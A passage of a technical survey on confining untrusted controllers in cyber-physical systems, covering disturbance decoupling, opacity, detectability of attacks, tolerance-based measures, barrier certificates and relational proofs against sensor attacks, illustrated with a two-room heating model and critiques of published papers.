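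If a measurement responds instantly to v, the feedback loop may not determine v. For example, if the measurement is y = x₁ + 2v and the control rule is v = 0.5y, then v = 0.5x₁ + v, which has no solution unless x₁ = 0. Padula and Ntogramatzidis prove that the condition that rules this out is independent of the conditions for decoupling and stability, so a designer can check it separately.

### Noninteracting control

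A related problem assumes that all the inputs cooperate. In *noninteracting control*, each command should steer its own output and leave the others alone. For the two rooms, the rules

u = r₁ − 0.05x₂,  v = r₂ − 0.05x₁

make each temperature depend on its own command, r₁ or r₂. To use this for confinement, one would give the untrusted controller r₁ and let trusted software compute u. Disturbance decoupling demands less trust, because it works whatever the untrusted controller does with the heater.

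Morse and Wonham (1969), in *Decoupling and Pole Assignment by Dynamic Compensation*, studied controllers with internal states. Such a controller can achieve decoupling in cases where one that reacts instantly cannot. Suppose a boiler warms both rooms at once, while a second heater acts on room 2 only through a slow radiator. If the boiler jumps to a higher setting, the radiator cannot cool quickly enough to keep room 2 from warming. A controller that raises the boiler setting gradually can lower the radiator's temperature at the same pace, so that the two effects on room 2 cancel throughout.

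### When the cancellation is not exact

The feedback v = −0.05x₁ is right only if heat really crosses the wall at the assumed rate. Let the true coupling be c, with the loss to the outdoors unchanged at 0.10. Holding u at 1 eventually warms room 2 by

c / (0.01 + 0.2c) without cancellation, and (c − 0.05) / (0.01 + 0.25c) with it.

| True coupling c | Change in room 2 without cancellation | With v = −0.05x₁ |
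|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.00 |
| 0.025 | 1.67 | −1.54 |
| 0.045 | 2.37 | −0.24 |
| 0.050 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 0.055 | 2.62 | 0.21 |
| 0.100 | 3.33 | 1.43 |

A coupling of 0.055 instead of 0.05 leaves an effect of 0.21 degrees, about 8 per cent of the original. This is an excellent result for comfort, but noninterference fails because C(A + GF)B = 0.005, and any error in c makes this number non-zero.

The problem is worse in the first row, where someone has insulated the wall without updating the controller. The heater in room 1 has no physical effect on room 2, but the feedback makes room 2 five degrees colder, so the cancellation itself creates a channel from u to x₂. When the coupling is below about 0.024, having no cancellation would be better.

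Ordinary feedback from room 2's thermometer reduces the error. Decoupling still lets the controller react to x₂, for example with v = −0.05x₁ − x₂. With c = 0.055, this reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.03 degrees. Feedback from x₂ without the cancellation would leave an effect of 0.31 degrees. Stronger feedback shrinks the effect further but never makes it zero.

Actuator limits can also break exact decoupling. Suppose that the heater in room 2 normally runs at about 0.2 degrees per hour and cannot cool, so that v is the larger of 0.2 − 0.05x₁ and zero. Room 2 settles at 1.33 degrees while u = 0. After u switches to 1, room 2 stays at that temperature for five hours. Then room 1 passes 4 degrees, v reaches zero, and room 2 drifts up to 2.5 degrees. A test that ended within those five hours would have found perfect decoupling. The cancellation stays exact as long as u never exceeds 0.53,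 so a guarantee against an opponent requires enforcing this limit.

Late measurements cause a smaller error. If the reading of x₁ arrives an hour late, the controller cancels the heat flow from an hour earlier. After u switches from 0 to 1, room 2 warms by up to 0.12 degrees, peaking after about seven hours, and then returns to normal because x₁ stops changing. But an untrusted controller can keep x₁ changing by varying u smoothly between 0 and 1 in a 42-hour cycle, and the temperature of room 2 then keeps swinging by about 0.08 degrees in each direction.

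A false reading does more harm than a late one. If an attacker makes the thermometer in room 1 read 10 degrees too high, the trusted controller removes an extra half degree per hour from room 2, which ends up 3.3 degrees colder. This is a larger change than the heater could cause through the wall with u = 1 and no cancellation. Because of the feedback, the trusted side has to protect the thermometer in room 1.

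### Switching and nonlinear plants

A door in the wall gives the plant two modes, with a coupling of, say, 0.05 when it is closed and 0.5 when it is open. Zattoni's *Stability issues in disturbance decoupling for switching linear systems* treats plants that switch between linear modes at times not known in advance, although the controller knows which mode is active. Decoupling then requires the source's directions in each mode to lie in V\*, which now denotes the largest single subspace that is controlled invariant in every mode and on which z = 0. If the controller can measure the source's input, it can cancel part of that input before it affects the plant, and the directions only need to lie in V\* + im G.

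In the two rooms, the states with x₂ = 0 form such a subspace. The controller uses −0.05x₁ when the door is closed and −0.5x₁ when it is open. If the door opens for an hour while room 1 is 6.7 degrees warm and the controller keeps using −0.05x₁, room 2 warms by about 1.9 degrees.

Zattoni's problem treats the switching times as external, so it compares runs in which the door opens at the same moments. If the door opens automatically when room 1 gets hot, the source can control when it opens, as in the earlier example of the boiler that cuts out. With v = 3 − 0.5x₁ and the door open, x₂′ = 3 − 0.6x₂, so room 2 tends toward 5 degrees instead of 20. The controller can prevent this by adding 0.45x₂ to v while the door is open, so that room 2 behaves the same in both modes.

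Switching can also make a plant unstable even if each of its modes is stable. Zattoni gives a computable sufficient condition for stability under arbitrary switching, but notes that some systems fail it even though decoupling is possible.

For nonlinear plants, one can differentiate z repeatedly with respect to time and check whether u ever appears. This generalises the earlier test, because in a linear plant the coefficient of u in the (k+1)-th derivative is CAᵏB. If the equations can be expanded in power series and u appears in no derivative, u has no effect on z. Unlike the linear test, this check may not end after n steps. Cancellation can also work in nonlinear plants. If heat flows between the rooms at a nonlinear rate q(x₁, x₂), the trusted controller can subtract q from v if it knows the function. Zattoni lists published work on decoupling for nonlinear systems and for systems with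 time delays.

### Hiding states from an eavesdropper

The subspace V\* also helps to describe what an observer can infer. A secret state is *opaque* if every sequence of outputs that can follow from it could also have come from some non-secret state. This is close to nondeducibility, with unknown inputs providing the alternative explanations. John and Katewa, in *Opacity vs. Security in Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024), study it for linear plants that move in discrete steps. Their eavesdropper knows the matrices and sees the outputs y but not the inputs. They distinguish four kinds of opacity:

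- Initial-state opacity hides the starting state, however long the eavesdropper listens.
- Current-state opacity hides the state at step k from someone who has heard the outputs up to step k.
- K-step opacity hides the state at step k even from someone who listens for K more steps.
- Infinite-step opacity hides it from someone who never stops listening.

Two subspaces determine all four cases. The *weakly unobservable subspace* contains the states from which some input keeps the output at zero forever. This is V\* in discrete time, with the unknown input in place of the trusted one. The *weakly unconstructible subspace* contains the states that the plant can reach while its output has been zero all along. If the plant can reach every state, a secret state is K-step opaque with respect to a given non-secret state exactly when some input can bring the plant to their difference by step k with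 zero output throughout, and some input can then keep the output at zero for K more steps. This follows from linearity, because the difference between two runs with the same outputs is a run whose output is always zero.

John and Katewa's example is a household whose energy use e follows a limit s that the supplier sets:

e(k+1) = 0.5e(k) + 0.5s(k),  s(k+1) = u(k),  y(k) = e(k).

The limit s(k) affects the meter only one step later, so it is hidden at time k and known at time k + 1. The system has current-state opacity but none of the other three kinds.

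In the two rooms, an occupant who records x₂ continuously and knows v can calculate x₁ = (x₂′ + 0.15x₂ − v)/0.05, and from x₁ the heater setting u, so nothing is opaque. But if the occupant reads the thermometer only once an hour, and the heater setting also changes only on the hour, any starting temperature in room 1 can produce the same readings, as long as u may take any value. A real heater has limits, and if u must stay between 0 and 1, two starting temperatures with the same readings can differ by at most 0.53 degrees. The occupant can then estimate x₁ well but cannot find it exactly. John and Katewa also give a condition for limited inputs, but it covers only initial-state opacity, and checking it may require a separate calculation for every length of time. Other researchers accept outputs that are close rather than identical, which leads to approximate opacity.

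### Opacity and undetectable attacks

An operator who looks for attacks in the outputs faces the same difficulty as an eavesdropper. John and Katewa call an attack undetectable if the outputs could also have come from an unattacked run with a different starting state. They prove that, if the attacker acts through the plant's normal inputs and no two combinations of inputs have the same effect, an undetectable attack exists exactly when some set of secret states has initial-state opacity. Both the attack and the opacity require a non-zero starting state from which some input can keep the output at zero.

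The paper illustrates the result with two households that report only their total consumption, so that an eavesdropper cannot learn what each one uses. Both start at 100 units, and the supplier lowers both limits to 50. Total consumption falls from 200 to 106.25 over five steps. If an attacker adds 50 to the first household's limit and subtracts 50 from the second's, the first household stays at 100 and the second falls to 6.25, but the total follows exactly the same path. Separate readings would expose the attack, but they would also reveal to the eavesdropper what each household uses.

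John and Katewa claim more generally that an opaque system always permits undetectable attacks. They prove that some attacked version of the plant admits an undetectable attack, but this is true of every observable plant, opaque or not, because the theorem allows attackers who can rewrite all the sensor readings. The informative part of their result is that if the plant is opaque, anyone who can act wherever the normal inputs act has an undetectable attack. For current-state opacity, the theorem also needs an extra condition, which the single household does not meet. An attack that only changes the household's limit will eventually show up in the meter readings.

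The trade-off also assumes that the eavesdropper and the operator see the same signals. If the households encrypted their separate readings, the supplier could detect the attack and the eavesdropper would still learn nothing from the total.

Decoupling similarly limits what an operator can detect. Once v = −0.05x₁ cancels the effect of room 1's heater on room 2, the thermometer readings in room 2 contain no information about that heater. An operator who wants to detect misuse of the heater has to monitor x₁ or v.

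### Hiding inputs with spare sensors

*On the Output Redundancy of LTI Systems* (Yang, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) describes how to hide an input while letting a legitimate user recover it. In a microgrid, for example, the operator needs to know the load currents, but these also reveal the customers' habits. Before transmitting the measurements, the defender adds a disturbance to them in directions that the legitimate user knows.

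This works only if the plant has more outputs than inputs. With p outputs and m hidden inputs, the disturbance can have at most p − m independent components, because the legitimate user must solve for both the inputs and the disturbance. The thermometer in room 2 alone gives one output for one input, which allows no disturbance. Adding the thermometer in room 1 allows a disturbance with one component.

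Their smallest example has three sensors, and the third always reads the sum of the other two. The defender adds a disturbance to the second reading. The legitimate user ignores that reading and recovers the true value by subtracting the first reading from the third. An eavesdropper who does not know which reading is false and fits all three by least squares spreads the error over them. A disturbance of 3 units shifts the fitted readings by −1, 2 and 1 units.

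Yang and colleagues also treat the harder case in which no sensor simply repeats the others, and simulate a microgrid with two generators. Both the operator and the eavesdropper reconstruct the load currents correctly without the disturbance, but adding it makes the eavesdropper's estimates wrong while the operator's remain accurate.

The simulated eavesdropper uses one standard method and does not try to learn how the disturbance works. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the disturbance's directions can do everything the operator can, and they leave stronger attackers to future work. Because the directions are fixed, an attacker only has to learn them once. In the three-sensor example, an eavesdropper who knew the true state at a single moment could compare it with the transmitted readings, see that only the second was false, and ignore that sensor from then on.

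## Measuring influence that cannot be removed

If a trusted controller's estimate of the wall's coupling is slightly wrong, an effect of about 0.2 degrees remains in room 2. Noninterference fails here just as it would for an effect of 20 degrees. To distinguish the two cases, we have to bound the effect instead of requiring that there be none. The bound can limit how easily someone could detect the effect, how far an attacker could push the plant, or how far apart two runs may drift.

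### How easily an operator could detect an attack

In *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems* (2016), Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues study a discrete-time linear plant with Gaussian noise in the state and the sensor readings. The source is an attacker who can add inputs to some actuators and false values to some sensors. The observer is the operator, who sees the readings.

Because of the noise, the readings follow a probability distribution even when nothing is wrong. Let q be the density of the readings in normal operation and p their density under attack. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

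D(p‖q) = ∫ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ) dy.

The logarithm measures how much more likely the attack makes a reading y, and the integral averages this over the readings that occur under attack. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Weerakkody and colleagues define the information flow as the divergence between the distributions of the whole sequence of readings with and without the attack, divided by the number of readings.

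A flow of zero means probabilistic noninterference, since the attacker's input leaves the distribution of the readings unchanged. In a plant without noise, any visible change makes the flow infinite. The measure compares the distributions of the readings with and without the attacker's input, so it captures the causal dependence that McLean wanted, whereas mutual information measures correlation.

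The link to detection is easiest to see with n independent readings, each with divergence D. The best detector adds up log(p(y)/q(y)) over the readings, where p is the density under attack and q is the density in normal operation, and raises an alarm if the total L is large. Under attack, L is close to nD when n is large, so an alarm threshold slightly below nD catches almost every attack. In normal operation, the average value of e^L is exactly 1, because the integral of q·(p/q) is the integral of p. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about e^(−nD).

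No detector can do much better. An alarm is a function of the readings, and processing data cannot increase the divergence. If a detector catches a share β of attacks and has a false-alarm probability α, this gives

nD ≥ β log(β/α) + (1−β) log((1−β)/(1−α)) ≥ β log(1/α) − log 2.

For β close to 1, α therefore cannot shrink much faster than e^(−nD). Weerakkody and colleagues take the general theorem, which also covers dependent readings, from Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta. As printed, their definition of the false-alarm probability is the probability of reporting normal operation when operation is normal, but the theorem needs the probability of reporting an attack in that case.

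For two Gaussian distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ²). Suppose an attacker runs the heater in room 1 at u = 0.04, which eventually warms room 2 by 0.1 degrees. An operator reads a thermometer in room 2 every hour, and each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. Then D = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 per reading. If the operator wants to catch 95 per cent of such attacks, the best detector has these false-alarm rates:

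| Readings | Time | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 day | 75% |
| 168 | 1 week | 17% |
| 720 | 30 days | 0.01% |

An effect that is practically invisible for a day is therefore obvious after a month.

Readings from a real plant usually depend on one another. A Kalman filter predicts each reading from the earlier ones, and in normal operation its scaled prediction errors are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The divergence is the same for these errors as for the readings. If the attacker's inputs do not depend on the readings, the flow is half the average squared shift that the inputs cause in the errors.

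### Undetectable but harmful

The operator wants the flow to be large. A small flow means only that the operator would struggle to notice the influence, not that the controller is confined.

Suppose the attacker controls both the heater in room 1 and the thermometer in room 2. They switch the heater on at u = 1 and subtract the warmth it adds from each reading. The readings have the same distribution as before, so the flow is zero, even though room 2 becomes 2.5 degrees warmer. Weerakkody and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, such an attack exists exactly when the plant is not *left invertible*, that is, when two different sequences of attacker inputs can produce the same readings. Here the attacker has two inputs and the operator only one reading, so the plant cannot be left invertible.

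The flow also depends on the instrument. If the thermometer's error had a standard deviation of 5 degrees instead of 0.5, the divergence in the example would fall from 0.02 to 0.0002. A worse thermometer would reduce the measured influence without changing the temperature of the room.

Dividing the total divergence by the number of readings hides short attacks. An attacker who shifts a single reading by three standard deviations causes a total divergence of 4.5, which averages to 0.006 over a month of hourly readings. The average tends to zero as the period grows, even though opening the wrong valve once can do all the damage.

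A similar effect hides replay attacks like Stuxnet's. Weerakkody and colleagues show that, under a common type of feedback control and a stability condition, the total divergence of such an attack stays bounded, so the flow tends to zero. The operator can prevent this by *watermarking*, adding small random changes to the commands that affect true readings but not replayed ones. This keeps the flow above a lower bound proportional to the watermark's variance. In 1,000 simulated runs of a vehicle moving along a line, each 200 steps long, the flow fell to zero without a watermark and stayed above the bound with one. The watermark raised the control cost by 40 per cent.

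### How far an attacker can push the plant

Rothstein Morris, Murguia and Ochoa (2017), in *Design-Time Quantification of Integrity in Cyber-Physical-Systems*, directly measure the damage an attacker can cause. They analyse the system before it is built, modelling it as a deterministic loop of controller, actuator, physical process and sensor. The attacker controls some of the sensor readings, commands or actuator signals and can change them in every cycle, but cannot change the controller's program.

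A system satisfies *k-process integrity* if any two states that differ only in what the attacker controls lead to the same values of the process variables k cycles later. An attacker's *k-controllability* is the number of different values the attacker can force these variables to take after k cycles.

The first definition considers one change at the start and measures its effect only at cycle k, so it can miss an effect that ends before cycle k or begins after it. The second lets the attacker interfere in every cycle.

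The case study is a water system with two tanks of capacity L. Water leaves tank 1 at a constant rate v₁ and tank 2 at a rate v₂. A single hose supplies water at rate w, which is at least v₁ + v₂, and can fill only one tank at a time. The controller fills tank 1 if its reading is below a threshold. Otherwise it fills tank 2 if that reading is low, and if neither reading is low it closes the hose. Rothstein Morris and colleagues work out by hand what three attackers can do, given enough time:

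| Attacker controls | Possible levels in tank 1 | Possible levels in tank 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Command to the hose | Empty to full | Empty to full |
| Reading of tank 2 | Normal range only | Empty to full |
| Reading of tank 1 | Empty to full | Empty to normal maximum |

The attacker who controls the command needs two cycles to affect the water, and the one who controls the tank 2 reading needs three, so a one-cycle test would not detect either attacker's influence.

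The last two rows differ because the controller gives priority to tank 1. An attacker who keeps reporting that tank 1 is low keeps the hose there until tank 2 is empty. False readings of tank 2 never affect tank 1, because the controller doesn't use the tank 2 reading to decide whether to fill tank 1.

Rothstein Morris and colleagues then change the controller so that it alternates between the tanks when both readings are low. They argue informally that the attacker with the reading of tank 1 can no longer empty tank 2, whose level would fall at most one cycle's outflow below its normal minimum. This holds only if w is at least 2v₂, which they do not assume. Let w = 4, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 3 litres per cycle. Under attack, tank 2 gains 4 litres and loses 6 every two cycles, so it drains at an average of one litre per cycle. A tank with 500 litres left would pass a 400-cycle test but be empty soon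 after 500 cycles.

The new controller also introduces another way to influence the tanks. An attacker who keeps reporting that tank 2 is low can take every second filling turn from tank 1, and can empty tank 1 if w is less than 2v₁. To protect both tanks, w has to be at least twice the larger outflow.

Counting values is a crude measure of harm. An attacker who can choose only between an empty tank and a full one has a controllability of 2, while one who can choose among 1,000 levels within a millimetre of each other has a controllability of 1,000. Rothstein Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a separate analysis is needed to determine whether the attacker can reach a dangerous state, and they include such an analysis in their case study. They expect parts of the proof to be automated but leave this to future work.

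For a linear plant, the largest deviation is easy to calculate. If two runs start from the same state and their commands never differ by more than 1, the observed variable can differ after time T by at most

∫₀ᵀ |C e^(As) B| ds,

and some choice of commands reaches this limit. In the two rooms, the expression inside the bars is (e^(−0.1s) − e^(−0.2s))/2, which is never negative, so the worst case is a heater that stays on the whole time. The limit therefore follows the earlier warming curve of room 2 for u = 1, which levels off at 2.5 degrees. A tolerance of half a degree holds for the first 5.9 hours and fails afterwards.

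The rooms have a long-run limit because they lose heat to the outdoors. A valve that leaks 0.01 litres per hour into a sealed tank has no such limit. The leak adds 7.2 litres in 30 days and eventually exceeds any fixed tolerance.

### Opacity with a tolerance

Tolerances are also useful for secrecy. Exact opacity requires every secret run to have a non-secret run with identical outputs. *On Approximate Opacity of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yin and Zamani, 2019) argues that this is too strict for physical signals, because no real instrument can distinguish arbitrarily close values. Under its *δ-approximate opacity*, the two outputs may differ by up to δ at every moment. A larger δ makes the property easier to satisfy but protects the secret only from observers with less precise instruments.

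Their first example has four states, A to D, and the system starts in A or in B, which is secret. If it starts in B, the first two readings are 0.1 and 0.35. No run from A stays within 0.1 of these values, but one stays within 0.15. An observer with a precision of 0.1 can therefore tell that the system started in B, but an observer with a precision of 0.15 cannot.

The definition fits an instrument that rounds its readings, but not one with random errors, because an observer can average out those errors. In the thermometer example, the 0.1-degree change would count as hidden forever at δ = 0.1, yet an observer could detect it with near certainty from a month of readings.

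To check a finite system, Yin and Zamani track every state consistent with the readings so far. For a system with N states, this can require N·2^N combinations, or about 32 billion for N = 30. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in all cases.

A plant with continuous variables has infinitely many states, so Yin and Zamani replace it with a finite model. Ordinary approximate simulation does not preserve opacity, so they require the plant and the model to match each other's steps, with outputs that differ by at most ε. If the model is δ-approximately opaque, the plant is (δ + 2ε)-approximately opaque. One ε comes from matching the plant's secret run to a run of the model, and the other from matching the model's non-secret run to a run of the plant. In one of their examples, δ and ε are both 0.1, so the original system is 0.3-approximately opaque.

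### Formulas about real-valued signals

Engineers often use signal temporal logic (STL) to write requirements for a single run. STL combines inequalities between real-valued signals with time limits, as in "the temperature stays below 25 degrees for the next two hours". *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017) explains that an STL formula also has a numerical value that measures how far a run is from satisfying or violating it.

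HyperSTL adds the quantifiers "for all runs" and "for some run" in front of such a formula and lets the inequalities mention several runs. For two runs π₁ and π₂ of the rooms with the same starting state and the same heating v, confinement with a tolerance of half a degree becomes

∀π₁ ∀π₂ : |x₂(π₁) − x₂(π₂)| ≤ 0.5 at every time from 0 to T.

If the heater is on in one run and off in the other, the value of the formula is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48 for T = 1 hour and 0.5 − 1.00 = −0.50 for T = 10 hours. The negative value indicates a violation, and its magnitude is the size of the violation. A testing tool can search for pairs of runs with lower and lower values. Any pair with a negative value is a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

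*On Verifying Timed Hyperproperties* (2018) notes that HyperSTL's inventors proposed it for testing, and that a model checker for it would be very difficult to build, especially for Simulink models. It studies a related logic, HyperMTL, for which existing timed-automata tools can handle much of the verification. *Task and Motion Planning of Dynamic Systems using Hyperproperties* (2025) uses HyperSTL to plan a system's actions.

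### Sampling pairs of runs

*Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, 2019) adds probabilities to the logic and uses statistical tests on sampled runs. The properties include a system's sensitivity to errors in its model. As an illustration of the statistics, if 300 randomly chosen pairs of runs all satisfy a formula, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs violate it.

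The percentage applies to commands drawn from the sampling distribution, and an attacker does not choose commands that way. Suppose a tester switches the heater in room 1 on or off at random every hour for 24 hours and compares each run with one in which the heater stays off. The tolerance is 2 degrees at the end of the day. Leaving the heater on throughout warms room 2 by 2.07 degrees, which exceeds the tolerance. Only ten of the 16.8 million possible on–off patterns exceed it, so 10,000 random tests would almost certainly miss them all. The tests correctly show that violations are rare, but an attacker can deliberately choose one of the ten patterns.

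### Barrier certificates for two runs

Anand, Murali and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Hyperproperties for Uncertain Dynamical Systems via Barrier Certificates*, point out that simulation and statistical checks give no sound guarantee. They instead use a *barrier certificate*, a function B of the state that is at most zero on the starting states, is positive on the bad states, and never increases from one step to the next. If such a function exists, no run can go from a starting state to a bad one.

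Two runs can be compared by taking two copies of the plant and using a barrier function B that depends on both states. For a tolerance δ, the bad states are the pairs whose outputs differ by more than δ. If the property only requires that a suitable second run exists, as opacity does, then for every input to the first copy there must be some input to the second that keeps B from increasing.

In *Verification of Approximate Opacity via Barrier Certificates*, Liu and Zamani (2021) use barrier certificates to prove approximate opacity. Failing to find a certificate does not show that a plant is insecure, so they also define a different certificate that proves a lack of approximate opacity. If the plant's equations are polynomials, a computer can search for a polynomial certificate by writing each condition as a sum of squares and solving a standard optimisation problem.

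Anand and colleagues report two case studies. In the first, an observer measures a car's speed with a precision of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 0.6, and should not learn whether the car started in a secret part of the road. The model has two state variables, position and speed, and the search for B took about 35 seconds. The second concerns the temperature of a single room under a given controller, and the search took about 19 seconds.

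Neither case is a hard test of comparing runs. The car's position does not appear in the equation for its speed. Apart from the limits of the road, a second car with the same speed and acceleration but a non-secret starting position therefore produces identical readings, so no tolerance is needed. If the second car copies the first car's acceleration, the function (v₁ − v₂)² − 0.0225 is a valid certificate. The published certificate instead uses a formula for the second car's acceleration that can exceed the model's limits. At speeds of 0.6 and 0.45, with the first car not accelerating, the formula gives 0.15, while the limit is 0.04. The formula for the room requires only that every run starting between 20.5 and 21.5 degrees stays between 20 and 25, which one can check for each run separately.

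Their condition that B never increases is also too strict for confinement. Two copies of the rooms, each with its own heater in room 1, can move from one pair of states to any nearby pair and back. B would therefore have to be constant on a small region, which makes a polynomial constant everywhere. No polynomial certificate of this type can prove that the two copies' temperatures in room 2 stay within 2.5 degrees of each other, although they do. It is enough that B never goes from zero or below to a positive value. The function max(|d₁|/7.5, |d₂|/2.5) − 1 satisfies this condition, where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the copies' temperatures in rooms 1 and 2.

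Size is another obstacle. A quadratic B for two copies of a plant with two variables has 15 coefficients, as in the car's certificate. For two copies of the fifty-room building, a quadratic B would have 5,151 coefficients, and a polynomial of degree four would have about 4.6 million.

*Secure-by-Construction Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) lists the verification of more general kinds of opacity as an open problem, and *On Approximate Opacity of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) extends approximate opacity to plants with random behaviour. Newer methods for finding barrier certificates do not need exact equations. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) trains a neural network as the certificate on a finite number of sampled runs, with a probabilistic guarantee that it also holds for new ones. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear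 Dynamics* (2026) needs only one sufficiently varied recorded run and relaxes the condition on single steps, but the method still scales poorly, according to the paper's conclusion. Both papers concern ordinary safety, and using their methods for confinement would require applying them to two copies of the plant, which doubles the number of variables.

### Joining components

In a linear plant, the effects of several controllers on one variable add up. If ten controllers each warm a room by 0.1 degrees, together they warm it by 1 degree. The KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so with the earlier thermometer it rises from 0.02 per reading for one controller to 2 for all ten. Even if each controller stays within a limit on divergence, their combined divergence can therefore be 100 times that limit.

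When two parts of a system physically affect each other, the total influence is larger than separate calculations for each part suggest. Suppose an engineer analyses the two rooms separately. With room 2 held at a constant temperature, setting u to 1 warms room 1 by 6.67 degrees. Each degree in room 1 warms room 2 by a third of a degree, so the engineer predicts that room 2 warms by 2.22 degrees. It actually warms by 2.50 degrees, because some of its heat flows back into room 1.

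If one component passes on a fraction g of any change in its neighbour, and the neighbour passes back a fraction h, the loop multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − gh). For the rooms, g = h = 1/3 and the factor is 1.125. With g = h = 0.9, it would be 5.3. If gh reaches 1, the tolerances of the separate parts can't be used to bound the effect in the joined system.

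## Proofs that compare an attacked system with an unattacked one

A tolerance limits an influence that nobody can remove, but sometimes a software change removes an attacker's influence on everything that matters, which makes an exact proof possible again. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Xiang, Fulton and Chong, 2021) shows how to write such proofs when the attacker controls some of the sensors. The method is to describe the system once as designed and once with arbitrary values for the attacked readings, then prove that the two versions agree on chosen variables. This is close to confinement, because the source is an untrusted party and the harm is a change in the plant.

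### Arbitrary readings

Xiang and colleagues use separate variables for a physical quantity and the controller's reading of it, whereas many hybrid programs use one variable for both. For a car, `v_p` is the actual speed and `v_s` is the reading, and each control cycle starts with `v_s := v_p`. The programs have the form `(ctrl; plant)*`, where `ctrl` contains only discrete steps and `plant` is a differential equation.

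The attacker controls a set S of sensor variables. The attacked program is the original with every assignment to a variable in S replaced by `v_s := ∗`, which assigns an arbitrary value. The model leaves out how the attacker falsifies the reading, and the plant's equations stay the same.

Their example is a car that approaches an obstacle at distance d. In each cycle of at most ε seconds, the controller either brakes at rate B or accelerates at rate A. It may accelerate only if

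2B·d_s > v_s² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2ε·v_s),

which guarantees that the car can still stop after a full cycle of acceleration. Take A = 2, B = 5 and ε = 1, in metres and seconds. At 20 metres per second, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 69.4 metres away. If the attacker sets the speed reading to zero, the limit drops to 1.4 metres. A car 45 metres from the obstacle could have stopped within 40, but now it may accelerate for a second. It then needs 48.4 metres to stop and has 24.

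### Robust safety and robust state

A program P is safe if φ → [P]ψ is true, where φ describes the permitted starting states and ψ is the safety condition. P is *robustly safe* against an attack if the attacked program is safe whenever P is. Robust safety can sometimes be proved without knowing whether P is safe, which helps with plants that are too complicated to verify. The drawback is that an unsafe program counts as robustly safe against every attack.

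The other property concerns a chosen set H of variables. Two looping programs are *H-equivalent* if, for every run of either, the other has a run with the same number of cycles, and the two runs agree on H at the start and at the end of every cycle. The high-integrity state H is robust if P and the attacked program are H-equivalent.

If H contains all the variables in φ and ψ, H-equivalence implies robust safety. If an attacked run started in a permitted state and ended by violating ψ, the matching run of P would do the same, so P would be unsafe. Robust safety does not imply H-equivalence. For example, an attacker who can only switch the heater in room 1 between 0 and 1 can change the temperature of room 2, but cannot warm it by more than 2.5 degrees from a cold start.

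H-equivalence has the same weakness as nondeducibility because it requires only that some matching run exists. If a sensor reading s replaces the command u in the earlier valve program `w := u ∪ w := ∗`, the original and attacked programs are equivalent on w, even though the attacker sets the valve whenever the first branch runs.

### Replacing one part at a time

Xiang and colleagues' *decomposition* technique proves H-equivalence for small parts of a program and combines the results with a few rules:

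- Every program is H-equivalent to itself.
- Equivalence on H implies equivalence on any smaller set. It also extends to variables that neither program mentions.
- If A is equivalent to B, and C to D, then `A; C` is equivalent to `B; D`, provided that H contains every variable that C or D reads.
- If A is equivalent to B, then `A*` is equivalent to `B*`, provided that H contains every variable that A or B reads.

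The condition on sequences is necessary. The programs `s := x` and `s := ∗` are equivalent on H = {x, y}. But if `y := s` follows, y equals x after the first program and can have any value after the second, because `y := s` reads s, which is not in H.

The technique therefore works when the controller removes the false reading before anything else uses it. One case study is an anti-lock braking system, which releases the brake when a wheel is about to lock. Earlier researchers had shown that a small electromagnet near the wheel-speed sensor can replace its signal. Xiang and colleagues' remedy is to install three sensors and let them vote:

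```
if (ω₁ = ω₂ ∨ ω₁ = ω₃) { ω := ω₁ } else { ω := ω₂ }
```

If at most one sensor reading is false, ω is the true wheel speed. The voting step is therefore equivalent to its attacked version, and the rules extend this equivalence to the whole system without any analysis of friction or braking torque.

The printed model of the brakes has two errors. It applies the brake when the wheel slips more than the target and releases it when the wheel slips less, which is backwards. Its starting condition also allows a wheel that is already locked, which violates the safety condition before the program runs. The printed system is therefore unsafe, so even the version with one sensor is robustly safe by definition, although Xiang and colleagues say that it is not. The equivalence proof for three sensors remains valid despite both errors.

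The vote also depends on honest sensors agreeing exactly. If they read 61.2, 61.3 and 61.1, no two are equal and the controller uses the second, so an attacker needs to compromise only that sensor. Taking the median would solve this problem, but a false reading could still shift the median slightly within the range of the honest readings, so exact equivalence would fail.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The next case study is MCAS, the software that pushed the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack. In many of the aircraft it relied on only one of two sensors, and false readings from a failed sensor contributed to two fatal crashes. Boeing's proposed fix compares the two sensors. Xiang and colleagues model the comparison by setting the angle to zero if the readings differ. They leave the flight dynamics, the pilots' inputs and the safety condition unspecified,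 because verifying comparable stabilisation systems is an open problem. They conclude that the fixed design is robustly safe and the original is not.

The program as printed supports neither conclusion. Even without an attack, it gives one of the two sensors an arbitrary reading. In the original design, MCAS can therefore already receive any angle, so an attack on either sensor allows no new behavior and the program is robustly safe. In the fixed design, the right sensor's reading may already be arbitrary when the left sensor is attacked. Both can then show the same false angle and pass the comparison, which cannot happen in the unattacked program.

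The argument works with a small change to the model. In the unattacked program, both sensors report the true angle, but MCAS may receive either that angle or zero. An attack on one sensor then produces the same two possibilities, so the programs are equivalent. Assuming that an angle of zero switches MCAS off, this proves that a single false sensor can do no more than that. The proof does not establish whether the aircraft is safe without MCAS.

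### Two copies in one program

Decomposition does not help when the effect of a false reading spreads through much of the program. For such cases, Xiang and colleagues adapt self-composition to hybrid programs. They combine the original and the attacked system in one program, with renamed variables for the attacked copy:

```
( c := ∗; ctrl; c₂ := c; ctrl₂;
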